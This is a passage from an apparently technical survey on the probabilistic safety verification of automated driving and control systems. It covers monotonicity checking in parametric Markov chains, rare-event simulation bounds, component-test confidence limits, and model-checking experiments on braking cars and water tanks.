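No shortcut of this kind can work for every chain, unless verification itself is easy. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether the safety probability f is at least λ for all parameter values in a region. Spel and colleagues turn this into a question about monotonicity by adding two states. One reaches the target with probability exactly λ. The other is a new starting state, which leads to the original start with probability x and to the λ state with probability 1 − x, where x is a new parameter. The value of the new starting state is

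```
(1 − x) · λ + x · f  =  λ + x · (f − λ)
```

This function never decreases as x increases if and only if f is at least λ everywhere in the region. A fast method for deciding monotonicity would therefore also be a fast method for verification.

Verifying monotonicity is as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. With a fixed number of parameters, it takes polynomial time in theory, though the algebra can still be slow in practice. According to *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025), the problem is coNP-hard even when every transition has its own parameter, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely.

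The algorithm of Spel and colleagues therefore has three possible answers: increasing, decreasing and unknown. A function can still be monotone when the answer is "unknown". In the example with two attempts, the chance of success rises with p between 0.6 and 0.9, since 2p − 1 is positive there. But the second state is locally decreasing at every p, so the local signs disagree and the algorithm returns "unknown". The same could happen with a braking model if a long-range detection does slight harm in one rarely visited state.

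Disproving monotonicity is often easier than proving it. Three parameter values along a line disprove it if safety falls between the first two and rises between the last two, as it does at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in the example. If sampling finds no such reversal and the algorithm returns "unknown", the value at the supposedly worst corner is still the true safety probability for those parameters, but it has not been proven to be a lower bound for the rest of the box.

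### Results on benchmarks

Spel and colleagues built a prototype on the model checker Storm and ran it on ten families of benchmark models. Four are not monotone, which 100 evenly spaced samples were enough to show. The prototype proved monotonicity for the other six without help from a user, although one of these is trivial, with a single state left after preprocessing. For the largest version of each of the remaining five, the times were:

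| Model | States | Parameters | Monotonicity check | Computing the solution function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission protocol (brp) | 131,075 | 2 | 13 s | out of memory |
| Anonymity protocol (crowds) | 10,633,591 | 2 | 1 s | under 1 s |
| Gambler | 65,121 | 1 | 21 s | over 4 h |
| Message authentication | 76,801 | 2 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Network address assignment (zeroconf) | 102,404 | 2 | 3 s | over 4 h |

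The times exclude building and preprocessing the model, which took almost four minutes for the anonymity protocol. For three of the models, the check finished in seconds, while computing the solution function ran out of time or memory. For the other two, the check saved no time because the solution function was just as quick to compute. None of the models contains a learned component or has more than two parameters, so these times are weak evidence of how long the check would take on a perception model with dozens of detection rates.

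A proof of monotonicity is useful only if it makes the later analysis faster. The baseline is parameter lifting, which bounds the solution function over a whole box of parameter values without assuming monotonicity. Lifting gives each state its own copy of a shared parameter, so the copies can take different values within the allowed interval. In the worst case, each copy is at one end or the other of its interval, so a model checker can find this case by letting a scheduler choose between the ends at each state.

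The resulting bound is valid but may be loose. For the car with safety probability (1 − p) · p and p between 0.25 and 0.75, the true minimum is 0.1875. Lifting allows the first reading to succeed with probability 0.75 and the later one with probability 0.25, which gives a bound of (1 − 0.75) × 0.25 = 0.0625. Splitting the interval at 0.5 raises the bound to 0.125, and further splits bring it closer to 0.1875.

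If every state is locally monotone in the same direction, lifting sets all the copies to the same end of the interval, so it is already exact. This limits what a monotonicity proof can add. When checking whether a whole box meets a requirement, we can use monotonicity to replace a model that has choices with an ordinary Markov chain, but Spel and colleagues found that this was only about 20% faster. The gain was larger when dividing the box into parts that meet the requirement and parts that do not. Both methods classified the first 90% of the box easily, but beyond that, using monotonicity was up to ten times faster on the anonymity and address-assignment models.

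The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) likewise concludes that proving monotonicity first is not always worthwhile. It notes that hill climbing, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the result, needs no such proof and performs especially well on monotone models because the best value is at a corner of the parameter box. For safety, hill climbing can show that a requirement fails by finding parameter values that violate it, but it cannot show that no worse values exist elsewhere in the box.

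### Combining monotonicity with parameter lifting

*Finding Provably Optimal Markov Chains* (Spel, Junges and Katoen, 2021) combines the two methods so that each improves the other. The algorithm searches for the highest probability of reaching a target, to within a chosen tolerance. If the target is a crash, that is the maximum failure probability, and subtracting it from one gives the minimum safety probability.

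Lifting gives a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability of reaching the target. If one state's lower bound is at least as high as another's upper bound, the order between them follows without any algebra. In one of the paper's examples, lifting shows that one state reaches the target with probability at least 1/2 and another with probability at most 3/8, although their order could not be determined from the model's structure alone.

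Monotonicity in turn helps lifting. Where a state is locally monotone, the direction of monotonicity determines which end of the interval the algorithm uses. Where the whole chain is monotone in a parameter, the algorithm fixes that parameter at the better end and never splits its interval again. Avoiding these splits matters because halving the intervals of ten parameters creates 1,024 boxes, and splitting half of those boxes the same way brings the total above 500,000.

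The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Parameters | Tolerance | Combined method | Lifting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRP | 10 | 0.1 | 11 s | 85 s |
| NRP | 12 | 0.1 | 98 s | 757 s |
| NRP | 14 | 0.1 | 718 s | out of memory |
| Evade | 561 | 0.1 | 21 s | out of memory |
| Herman | 1 | 0.1 | 128 s | 35 s |
| Maze | 9,999 | 0.1 | 166 s | under 1 s |
| Maze | 9,999 | 0.05 | 182 s | over 30 min |

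The NRP models are monotone in all their parameters. The checker proved this for only one parameter, but that still made the search about eight times faster. Herman's protocol has a single parameter and is not monotone in it, so the extra work brought no benefit. At a tolerance of 0.05, the combined method ran out of time on the version in the table, which lifting alone solved in 54 seconds. On the maze, lifting alone was far quicker than the combined method at the loose tolerance but could not reach the tighter one.

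Spel and colleagues report that the combined method is up to two orders of magnitude faster than lifting alone. In their published times, the largest speed-up is about eightfold when both methods finished and each took at least a second. The main advantage of the combined method is that it solved several models that lifting alone could not.

### Monotonicity as a comparison of two states

The hardness proof turned a comparison of two states into a question about monotonicity. Engelen and colleagues found a way to go in the other direction. From a given parametric Markov chain, they construct a second one that represents the derivative of the first. A derivative can be negative or larger than 1, and a probability cannot, so the construction shifts and scales it:

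```
df/dp = β + N · g
```

Here g is the probability of reaching the target in the new chain, and β and N are constants. The derivative is never negative if g is always at least −β/N. We can check this by adding a state that reaches the target with probability −β/N and testing whether the start of the new chain ever has a lower probability of reaching the target than that state.

In the example with two attempts, the derivative is 2p − 1, so β is −1, N is 2 and g is p. The derivative is nonnegative when p is at least 1/2, which is true throughout the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, where the local signs were inconclusive.

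For larger models, the new chain can be much bigger than the original. Its size is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the original size but more slowly than an exponential. The construction covers simple chains, whose parameters can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. Engelen and colleagues did not implement it, so nobody has measured whether it helps in practice.

Their experiments test a separate step, which merges states that have the same value for all parameter choices. Merging helped greatly on models designed to contain many such states. One shrank from 873 states to 33, and the monotonicity check that followed took less than a second instead of almost three hours. On established benchmarks, merging made little difference. The retransmission models shrank by more than half, but their checks had taken less than a second anyway. The time for a small anonymity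 model fell from 82 to 72 seconds, and a larger one exceeded the four-hour limit with or without merging. Three of the model families that Spel and colleagues had used did not shrink.

The larger anonymity model seems to have the same settings as one that the 2019 prototype checked in a second. That prototype first applied Storm's reduction to the model, which may explain the difference in running time. If so, preprocessing can affect running time more than the monotonicity check does.

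### Models with unresolved choices

All these algorithms analyse Markov chains, but the abstraction of the braking car also contains unresolved choices. Corner evaluation still works there if safety rises with p under every scheduler. The minimum of several rising functions also rises, so the minimum safety probability is lowest at the bottom of the interval. However, monotonicity is difficult to prove for all schedulers at once, and in 2019 Spel and colleagues left models with choices to future work.

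*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) addresses systems built from several such models. It defines monotonicity for different classes of scheduler and proves a theorem that lets an engineer establish that the combined system is monotonic by analysing its components. The braking model has this form, with the detector and the car as separate components. An engineer would still have to analyse both, because a better detector makes the car with the weak light brake less safe, and the detector's model alone would not show this.

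## Bounding failure probability from a limited number of simulation runs

Checking a parametric Markov chain requires its transition probabilities. An engineer testing a car may have only a simulator, a program that takes a scenario and returns whether the car crashed. Each run can take a long time, and crashes may be so rare that thousands of random runs produce none. But if making a scenario harsher never turns a crash into a safe run, each run also determines the outcome of many other scenarios. A few well-chosen runs can then bound the failure probability.

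### What a single run proves

Suppose a deterministic simulator has two perturbation parameters, such as fog density and sensor noise, that each range from 0 to 1, with higher values being harsher. If a run fails at (0.6, 0.5), every setting at least as harsh in both parameters also fails. If a run is safe at (0.5, 0.4), every setting at least as mild in both is also safe.

If the two parameters are independent and uniformly distributed, the area of a region in the unit square is its probability. Three runs then give these bounds on the failure probability:

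| Run | Outcome | Newly settled area | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | failure | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | safe | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | failure | 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The third run proves failure in an area of 0.14, but 0.08 of that overlaps the area from the first run.

If monotonicity holds, these bounds are certain. By contrast, two failures in three random runs give a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The engineer can also choose which settings to simulate, because the distribution of settings is used only to calculate areas. If the car moves to a foggier region, the engineer can calculate new bounds from the same runs.

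The next run should fall in the undecided part of the square. At (0.8, 0.3), for example, a failure would raise the lower bound to 0.30, and a safe run would reduce the upper bound to 0.71. A run at (0.7, 0.9) would change neither bound, because the first run already implies a failure there.

A simulator with random events becomes deterministic if its random draws are treated as inputs. In the paper version of the braking model, each reading can use a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and detection succeeds if that number is at most the detection probability. The car that starts at 26 m crashes only if the first number is above 0.711 and the second is above 0.870. These failures fill one corner of the unit square, with an area of 0.289 × 0.130 = 0.038, which matches the safety probability of 0.962. Three runs would be enough to find this area almost exactly: a failure just beyond (0.711,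 0.870) and safe runs at (0.711, 1) and (1, 0.870).

Monotonicity now has to hold for individual runs, which is a stronger condition than requiring the safety probability to fall as conditions get worse. The car with the weak light brake violates it. If its detector works 90% of the time, the car is safe only when the detector misses at 29 m and succeeds at 11 m, so it crashes in 91% of runs. Suppose a safe run used the numbers 0.95 and 0.5 for those two readings. Under the method, all pairs of lower numbers would also count as safe. These pairs cover 47.5% of the square, so the bound on the failure probability would be 0.525.

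The method would never detect this mistake, because it does not test settings it has already classified. A verifier can set aside some runs to check those settings. In the first example, if 100 random runs in the supposedly safe rectangle were all safe, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 3% of the rectangle fails. That would add at most 0.006 to the upper bound.

### Why extra parameters widen the bounds

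A run at the centre of the unit square determines the outcome in a quarter of the square. With d parameters, it determines the outcome in only 2^−d of the volume, which is 6% for four parameters and 0.1% for ten. Most other settings are harsher in some parameters and milder in others, so the run gives no information about them.

The bounds also tighten more slowly as the number of parameters, d, grows. If we divide each parameter's range into m steps, we get m^d cells. The boundary between safe and failing settings typically passes through a number of cells proportional to m^(d−1), and these are the cells that need runs. Their total volume is proportional to 1/m, so halving the gap between the bounds requires doubling m. That takes about twice as many runs with two parameters, eight times as many with four, and 512 times as many with ten.

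Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reports how wide the gap remained after 200 steps on a test function with a known failure probability. The table gives the gap as a multiple of that probability:

| True failure probability | 2 parameters | 3 parameters | 4 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.09 | 2.38 |
| 0.005 | 0.28 | 1.66 | 5.40 |
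| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 2.65 | 8.59 |

With four parameters, the upper bound was typically several times the true value, which Bousquet calls "a bit frustrating" for industrial practice. Driving simulations can have many more parameters. If each random reading counts as a parameter, a three-second simulation of a car that takes ten readings a second has thirty.

An engineer can also get guaranteed bounds by assuming a limit on how fast the outcome changes, rather than the direction in which it changes. The simulator then has to return a safety margin, and the engineer needs a number L such that the margin changes by at most L times the largest change in any parameter. If L is 10 and a run is safe with a margin of 0.5, every setting within 0.05 of it in each parameter is also safe. With many parameters, the bounds still converge slowly. For d parameters, the guaranteed gap between them after n runs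 shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), and no algorithm can improve on that rate under the same general assumptions. L is also difficult to determine for a complicated simulator, and the only application of the method Bousquet knew of was a toy problem with one parameter.

### Monotonic reliability methods

The bounds from single runs come from structural reliability, a field that estimates how likely structures such as dikes and pressure vessels are to fail. De Rocquigny proposed them in 2009 under the name monotonic reliability methods and used them to compute flood probabilities. *Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities Under Monotonicity Constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) formalised the method and added a statistical estimate that lies between the bounds.

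When failures are rare, the method places its first runs along the diagonal towards the harshest corner, setting every parameter to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 and so on, until a run fails. With two parameters and a failure probability of 0.001, the first failure cannot occur before the fifth run, because a failure at the fourth would mean the failure probability is at least 0.0039. After the first failure, the method draws each new setting at random from the undecided region.

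Let p be the failure probability, and p⁻ and p⁺ the current bounds. A setting drawn from the undecided region fails with probability

```
(p − p⁻) / (p⁺ − p⁻)
```

We can turn each run into an estimate of p by recording p⁺ if it fails and p⁻ if it is safe. The average of this estimate is p and its variance is (p − p⁻)(p⁺ − p), compared with p(1 − p) for an ordinary random run. With the bounds 0.26 and 0.80 from the example and a true p of 0.5, the variance is 0.072 instead of 0.25. One run therefore gives about as much precision as three and a half ordinary ones, and this advantage grows as the bounds tighten.

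Bousquet combines the runs by maximum likelihood, which gives more weight to runs with a smaller variance. He proves that, for a large number of runs, the combined estimate has a variance below p(1 − p)/n, the variance of ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. The proof needs technical conditions on how the bounds converge, and he describes one of them as intuitive but difficult to check. In his tests, the estimate tended to be too high with few runs, and he corrects for this with a neural network constrained to be monotone. The estimate can still be too high or too low, and only the bounds are guaranteed.

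A flood model shows the difference between the estimate and the bounds. The model calculates the water level in a river 300 m wide and counts a failure when the water rises above a dike at 55.5 m. In one version, only the river's discharge and the friction of its bed are uncertain. The other adds the height of the bed at both ends of the section. The table gives the standard deviation of the corrected estimate relative to its mean, and the gap between the bounds relative to the failure probability:

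| Runs | Spread, 2 parameters | Gap, 2 parameters | Spread, 4 parameters | Gap, 4 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 48% | 82% | 1,400% |
| 200 | 6% | 24% | 35% | 800% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 5.6% | 20% | 300% |

After 1,000 ordinary Monte Carlo runs, the spread is 60% with two parameters and 31% with four, so monotonicity helps far more in the smaller problem. With four parameters, the failure probability is about 0.010, and the guaranteed bounds are 0.03 apart after 1,000 runs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval from the same number of runs would be about 0.012 wide, but it would sometimes miss the true value.

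### Importance sampling and missed failures

Failures on the road are much rarer than these floods. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a human accident rate of about 1.5 per 100 million miles. If a simulated scenario fails with probability 10⁻⁸, ordinary sampling needs 100 million runs on average to produce one failure.

Importance sampling draws harsh settings more often than they occur in reality and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a single input has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when it is 4 or more, which has probability 0.000032. If we draw the input from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead, half the runs fail. Each failure at x gets weight e^(8−4x), the ratio of the real probability density to the one used for sampling.

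The method can badly underestimate the failure probability if the system has a second way to fail. Suppose the system also fails at −4 or less, which doubles the failure probability to 0.000063. Draws centred on 4 almost never reach −4, so the estimate stays near 0.000032. The calculated error still looks small because the observed failures all come from one region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that an estimate of this kind can be far too low with no sign of the problem in the data.

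To avoid this, some of the draws should be centred on each dominating point of the failure set. For independent standard normal inputs, the first dominating point is the failure closest to the average setting, which is also the most likely failure. It covers all failures on the far side of the plane that passes through it at right angles to the line from the average. If there are failures on the near side, the one closest to the average is the next dominating point, and the search continues until every failure is covered.

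When the sampling covers every dominating point, the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows only as a power of log(1/p), where p is the failure probability. With ordinary sampling, it grows in proportion to 1/p. Reducing p from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ doubles the logarithm but multiplies 1/p by 10,000. However, finding the dominating points requires knowledge of the failure set, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

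### Learning a region that contains every failure

Arief and colleagues solve this by assuming orthogonal monotonicity. A failure set is orthogonally monotone if, whenever it contains a setting, it also contains every setting at least as extreme in all inputs. This is the same assumption as before, with inputs measured outwards from an origin. Every safe run rules out failures in the box between it and the origin. The region outside all these boxes is an outer approximation, which means it contains the whole failure set.

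The probability of this region is the upper bound that monotonic reliability methods use. Importance sampling could estimate it directly, but the edge of the region is a staircase with a great many corners, and these create dominating points that the real failure set does not have. Arief and colleagues therefore replace the staircase with a smoother boundary in four steps:

1. They train a neural network to separate the failing runs from the safe ones.
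2. They adjust its threshold until every setting that the network classes as safe lies inside the box of an actual safe run.
3. They find the dominating points of the remaining region one at a time, using integer programming, which can represent this type of network exactly.
4. They run importance sampling around those points to estimate the region's probability.

After the second step, the network cannot class any failure as safe, however badly it was trained. A poor network only makes the region larger and the upper bound looser. Arief and colleagues call the method's guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate. If an engineer chooses a tolerance of 10% and an error rate of 5%, for example, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 10% below the true failure probability p. The required number of runs grows only as a power of log(1/p). The first paper proves this for normally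 distributed inputs, and the longer paper extends it to other distributions whose extreme values are sufficiently rare. A similar procedure that starts from the failing runs gives a lower bound.

The first test was an artificial problem with two inputs, two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. With 30,000 samples, the true value always lay between the upper and lower bounds. Cross-entropy, a general-purpose method that adjusts its sampling distribution step by step, found only one of the dominating points when restricted to a single normal distribution. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its estimated relative error was usually below 5%. The new method took its first-stage samples from the same flawed run and still produced valid bounds.

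In this test, the staircase's upper bound was up to a hundred times higher than the network's. But if both use the same safe runs, the network's region contains the staircase's region, so the exact probability of the network's region cannot be lower. The difference must come from sampling error or from approximations in the implementation. The staircase estimates were very noisy, with relative errors above 500% in the hardest case. The network's advantage is therefore that importance sampling can estimate its region's probability accurately.

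### The car-following experiment

The second test simulates an automated car following a human-driven one for 60 seconds. Every four seconds, the simulator draws a normally distributed action that affects the lead car's acceleration, so the problem has 15 random inputs. A run fails if the distance between the cars drops below zero. The Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule common in traffic simulations, controls the automated car. The experiment therefore does not test a learned controller, and the only neural network in it is part of the test method.

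Arief and colleagues gave each method 10,000 samples and varied a parameter that limits how hard the automated car can accelerate and brake. At one setting, the staircase had 5,644 dominating points and the network had 42. The search for the staircase's points took four times as long, and the staircase estimates had about three times the relative error. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation produced no crashes. According to Arief and colleagues, their method would need 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, while ordinary simulation would need 3.7 months.

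Unlike the artificial problem, this one has no known true value, so the evidence that the bounds are valid is that they are consistent with each other and with the better-performing estimates. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution again gave a lower estimate than more flexible methods, and Arief and colleagues take this as a sign that it was too low.

The certificate also does not strictly apply, because Arief and colleagues describe the driving problem only as close to orthogonally monotone. Exact monotonicity is doubtful because if the lead car brakes harder early on, the automated car also slows down, which could make a later emergency stop less dangerous. They claim that their method is "empirically more robust" than the alternatives on nearly monotone problems, citing this experiment as their example, but they do not calculate how much a small violation of monotonicity could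 change the bound. For problems that are clearly not monotone, they suggest training a network to map the inputs to new variables in which the failure set is monotone, but they have not tested this.

### Confidence limits from component tests

An engineer may have test results for a system's parts but no simulator of the whole system. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) uses monotonicity to compute a lower confidence limit on the system's reliability from such results. Suppose a system works only if both of its components work. The first component passed all six of its tests, and the second passed all eight. If the components' reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the system's reliability is r₁r₂ and the probability of these test results is r₁⁶r₂⁸.

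A Buehler limit, named after the statistician who introduced it in 1957, is the lowest system reliability that is still compatible with the tests. For 90% confidence, it is the smallest r₁r₂ among the pairs that give a result at least as good as the observed one a probability above 0.1. Every test passed, and no result can be better than that, so the condition is r₁⁶r₂⁸ > 0.1. The limit is reached when r₂ is 1 and r₁ is 0.1^(1/6), which gives 0.6813. Multiplying separate 95% limits for the two components is simpler but gives only 0.417.

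For most systems, a computer has to search for this minimum, and an incomplete search gives a limit that is too high. For example, the pair (0.85, 0.85) satisfies the condition and has a system reliability of 0.7225. But if the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's reliability is only 0.72. An engineer who reported 0.7225 whenever all the tests succeeded would then overstate the reliability 11.3% of the time, more than the permitted 10%. Scheduler sampling can also give a limit that is too high when its search is incomplete.

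Li avoids the problem by dividing the possible values of r₁ and r₂ into boxes. Both the system's reliability and the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one rise with each component's reliability, so two corners are enough to bound them throughout a box:

- If the probability is below 0.1 at the upper corner, no pair in the box is compatible with the tests, and the algorithm discards the box.
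- If the probability is at least 0.1 at the lower corner, that corner gives the lowest compatible reliability in the box.
- Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the box and may split it later.

The calculation can stop at any time and still give a valid confidence limit, which is the lowest reliability among the lower corners of the remaining boxes and any compatible corners already found. With boxes 0.1 wide, every box where r₁ is at most 0.6 is excluded, because 0.6⁶ is 0.047. Checking the other boxes gives a limit of 0.54, at the lower corner of the box from 0.6 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 1. Even this coarse grid improves on 0.417. After 184 splits, Li's algorithm certified a limit of 0.68128, within 0.00001 of the ideal value, in about 6 milliseconds. When the components passed four of six and seven of eight tests, the certified limit was 0.315, compared with 0.144 from the simpler approach.

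In this case monotonicity follows from the structure of the system if the components are independent and a working component never harms the system. The braking car that starts at 26 m has such a structure if we treat its two readings as components, but the car with the weak light brake does not. Li tested the algorithm only on systems with one or two components and considers the number of components the main unsolved difficulty.

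## Model-checking experiments on braking and water tanks

Listing every scheduler is possible only in tiny models, but trimming is meant to make large ones manageable. So Cleaveland and colleagues also tried trimming on larger models of the braking car and the water tanks. They measured how much computing time it saved and how much it changed the safety estimate. For one starting state, they also compared the estimate with simulated crashes.

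### Data from simulated drives and sensors

The braking experiments use CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the perception model, Cleaveland and colleagues drove a car towards the Prius 500 times at constant speed, starting 200 m away, and ran YOLOv3 on the camera images. This gave them 180,500 images with known distances. The perception model groups these images by distance, in 10 m bins, and by which of the detector's last three raw outputs were detections. The 20 bins and eight possible histories give up to 160 groups, each with its own detection probability, based on about 1,100 images on average.

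The images provide less information than the same number of independent images would, because each run contributes about 18 images to every bin, taken roughly half a metre apart in the same weather. Cleaveland and colleagues note that successive detections are correlated for these reasons, so their model takes recent outputs into account. The data also come only from cars travelling at constant speed. A braking car moves less between images, so its successive detections may be more strongly correlated than those in the data.

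A second set of 300 simulations tested the complete system of detector, filter and braking rule. The car started 160 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and crashed in 20 runs, or 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the crash probability is 0.04 to 0.10, which puts the safety probability between 0.90 and 0.96. These runs were not used to build the perception model, although both sets used the same simulator and obstacle.

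The water tank experiments use random errors in place of a learned sensor, so they need no images. The errors come from a mixture of normal distributions with a longer tail towards readings that are too high. Taking 100 readings at each level of a 100-unit tank gives 10,000 readings. The perception model pools them into one error distribution for all levels, so it understates the larger errors in the middle of the tank and overstates those near the top and bottom. It also treats every error of more than 6 units as a reading of completely full or completely empty.

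### Run times and safety values

Cleaveland and colleagues used PRISM to run two model-checking experiments on each system. For the car, they first fixed the start at 160 m and 20 m/s and varied the width of the distance cells. Across the widths they tried, trimming shortened the run time, and the trimmed model's safety probability stayed below the simulated one. They then fixed the cell width and varied the starting distance and speed. The untrimmed model took about ten times as long as the trimmed one and gave similar safety probabilities.

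Trimming saved more time on the water tanks, making the analysis up to a hundred times faster. Several of the untrimmed models took more than an hour to check. The trimmed and untrimmed models again gave very similar safety probabilities, both for half-full tanks with different cell widths and for tanks that started at other levels.

Trimming cannot lower the minimum, so any difference between the two models in these experiments must be an increase, apart from numerical error. The paper plots the values but does not state the largest increase.

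Only the first braking experiment includes a comparison with simulated runs. In the tank experiments, Cleaveland and colleagues compare the trimmed and untrimmed models only with each other, which measures the effect of trimming but doesn't test whether either estimate is conservative for the simulated tanks.

### Trimming with the order reversed

As a control experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues trimmed both systems with the order reversed. Where a car could move to several cells, they deleted the steps to the nearer and faster ones. In the tanks, they deleted the steps to levels further from the middle. The safety probabilities were very high, which they take as further evidence that the original orders are fairly accurate.

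In the control, trimming with the reversed order raised the minimum a lot, so the steps it deleted included some of the most dangerous ones. This rules out the explanation that the values were similar only because it hardly matters which cell the system enters next. If that were true, trimming in either direction would have left the minimum almost unchanged, and the agreement between the trimmed and untrimmed models would be no evidence for the order.

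However, the reversed-trimming control cannot detect occasional wrong comparisons. In the earlier counterexample with two braking strengths, suppose a model leaves open whether the car is moving at 6, 7, 8 or 9 m/s when it is 20 m away. The true minimum is 0.344, at 8 m/s. Ordinary trimming keeps only 9 m/s and gives 0.500, while reversed trimming keeps only 6 m/s and gives 0.781. Reversed trimming looks much worse, as it did in the experiment, even though ordinary trimming also overestimates the minimum.

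The grid of cells also exaggerates the difference. Suppose a car travels at 12 m/s without detecting the obstacle, the time step is one second and the distance cells are 5 m wide. At each step, the car's possible positions overlap two cells. Ordinary trimming keeps the nearer one and reversed trimming the further one:

| Time | Real car | Ordinary trimming | Reversed trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60–65 m | 60–65 m | 60–65 m |
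| 1 s | 48–53 m | 45–50 m | 50–55 m |
| 2 s | 36–41 m | 30–35 m | 40–45 m |
| 3 s | 24–29 m | 15–20 m | 30–35 m |

After three seconds, reversed trimming puts the car farther from the obstacle than any real car that started in the same cell would be. The high safety probability in the control may therefore come partly from this extra distance, which exists only in the model.

Deleting choices at random would be a fairer control, because it would show whether the order does better than chance. Scheduler sampling is similar, since a random scheduler keeps one randomly chosen step in every state.

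### Results of scheduler sampling

For scheduler sampling, Cleaveland and colleagues used a different model checker, MODEST, and the stricter trimming rule. They drew ten schedulers from the untrimmed model and either ten or one from the trimmed model, then kept the lowest safety estimate. The table gives averages over ten repetitions for the braking car, with run times in brackets:

| Start | Untrimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 1 scheduler |
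|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m, 14 m/s | 0.991 (171 s) | 0.919 (201 s) | 0.962 (15 s) |
| 130 m, 18 m/s | 0.962 (603 s) | 0.802 (179 s) | 0.831 (11 s) |
| 160 m, 14 m/s | 0.993 (203 s) | 0.919 (250 s) | 0.943 (17 s) |
| 160 m, 18 m/s | 0.966 (608 s) | 0.802 (228 s) | 0.846 (12 s) |

Starting from 160 m at 18 m/s, trimming lowers the estimated safety probability with ten schedulers from 0.966 to 0.802, which raises the estimated failure probability from 3.4% to 19.8%. In every row, one scheduler from the trimmed model gives a lower estimate than ten from the untrimmed model and takes 2% to 9% as long. Trimming also gave lower estimates for the water tanks with a tenth of the schedulers.

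A lower estimate is better here because sampling is supposed to find the minimum, and the untrimmed results are far above it. Every scheduler of the trimmed model is also a scheduler of the untrimmed one. Single schedulers from the trimmed model average 0.846 in the last row, so the untrimmed minimum can't be much above that, and the untrimmed result of 0.966 overestimates it by about 0.12 or more. This conclusion holds even if the order is wrong, so it is stronger evidence for trimming than the reversed-order control.

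The difference between one and ten trimmed schedulers is less meaningful. Cleaveland and colleagues estimated each scheduler's safety probability to within 0.05 with 80% confidence, and the lowest of ten such estimates is likely to be too low. If the errors are normally distributed and only just meet that tolerance, it will be about 0.06 too low on average, even if all ten schedulers are equally safe. The gaps between the last two columns are only 0.024 to 0.044, so simulation error could explain all of them. Comparing ten untrimmed schedulers with one trimmed scheduler avoids this problem because the bias lowers only the untrimmed result.

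With the same number of schedulers, sampling the trimmed model took about a fifth longer than sampling the untrimmed one at 14 m/s, but was about three times faster at 18 m/s. Cleaveland and colleagues nevertheless describe the sampling times with and without trimming as about the same.

The four rows also amount to fewer than four separate tests. With ten trimmed schedulers, the estimates from 130 m and 160 m are identical at each speed, probably because the car doesn't start braking until it is much closer, so the extra 30 m makes almost no difference.

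### Why a raised minimum can still be conservative

In the models small enough to enumerate, trimming raised the minimum safety probability above that of the untrimmed model, so Cleaveland and colleagues describe trimming as not conservative. They also call the larger braking model "empirically conservative", which is compatible because there they compare the trimmed estimate with the crash rate in CARLA.

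Two relations hold between these quantities:

```
untrimmed minimum ≤ trimmed minimum              always
untrimmed minimum ≤ true safety probability      if the untrimmed model is conservative
```

Neither determines whether the trimmed minimum is above or below the true safety probability. That depends on whether the error from wrong deletions is larger than the margin between the untrimmed minimum and the true probability.

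The car at 12 m/s shows where this margin comes from. After three seconds, the untrimmed model allows a scheduler to put the car in the cell from 15 to 20 m, although a real car from the starting cell would be no closer than 24 m. Ordinary trimming keeps this sequence of cells, so the trimmed model's estimate of the car's position is just as pessimistic. A wrong comparison elsewhere may raise the safety estimate by less than the margin.

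Suppose the true safety probability is 0.94 and the untrimmed minimum is 0.85. If wrong deletions add 0.03, the trimmed estimate is 0.88, which is still conservative. With smaller cells, the untrimmed minimum might be 0.93, and the same error would raise the estimate to 0.96, which is too high. Smaller cells normally make an estimate more accurate, but in a trimmed model they can also remove the margin that kept the estimate conservative despite a mistake in the order. The first braking experiment partly tested this by varying the cell width, and the trimmed estimate stayed below the simulated safety probability at every width tried.

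The sampling results suggest that the braking model underestimates safety by a fairly large margin. At 18 m/s from 160 m, its untrimmed minimum is at most about 0.85, while the simulated safety probability at 20 m/s is probably at least 0.90. If the slower car is at least as safe as the faster one, the model underestimates safety at 18 m/s by about 5 percentage points or more. This argument assumes that the slower car is at least as safe, but only for these two speeds.

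The simulations could not reveal a small overestimate of safety, because their confidence interval is 6 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 runs instead of 300. The simulations also cover only one starting state. Even if trimming is conservative there, it may overestimate safety from a starting state where the untrimmed model has less margin.

### A finer water-tank model

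Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) later measured this margin for two untrimmed water tanks, modelled with cells one unit wide. They computed the minimum safety probability over the next ten steps from 51,005 starting states, which cover every combination of 101 levels in each tank and five controller states. The calculation took about 24 hours, with 50 copies of PRISM running at a time.

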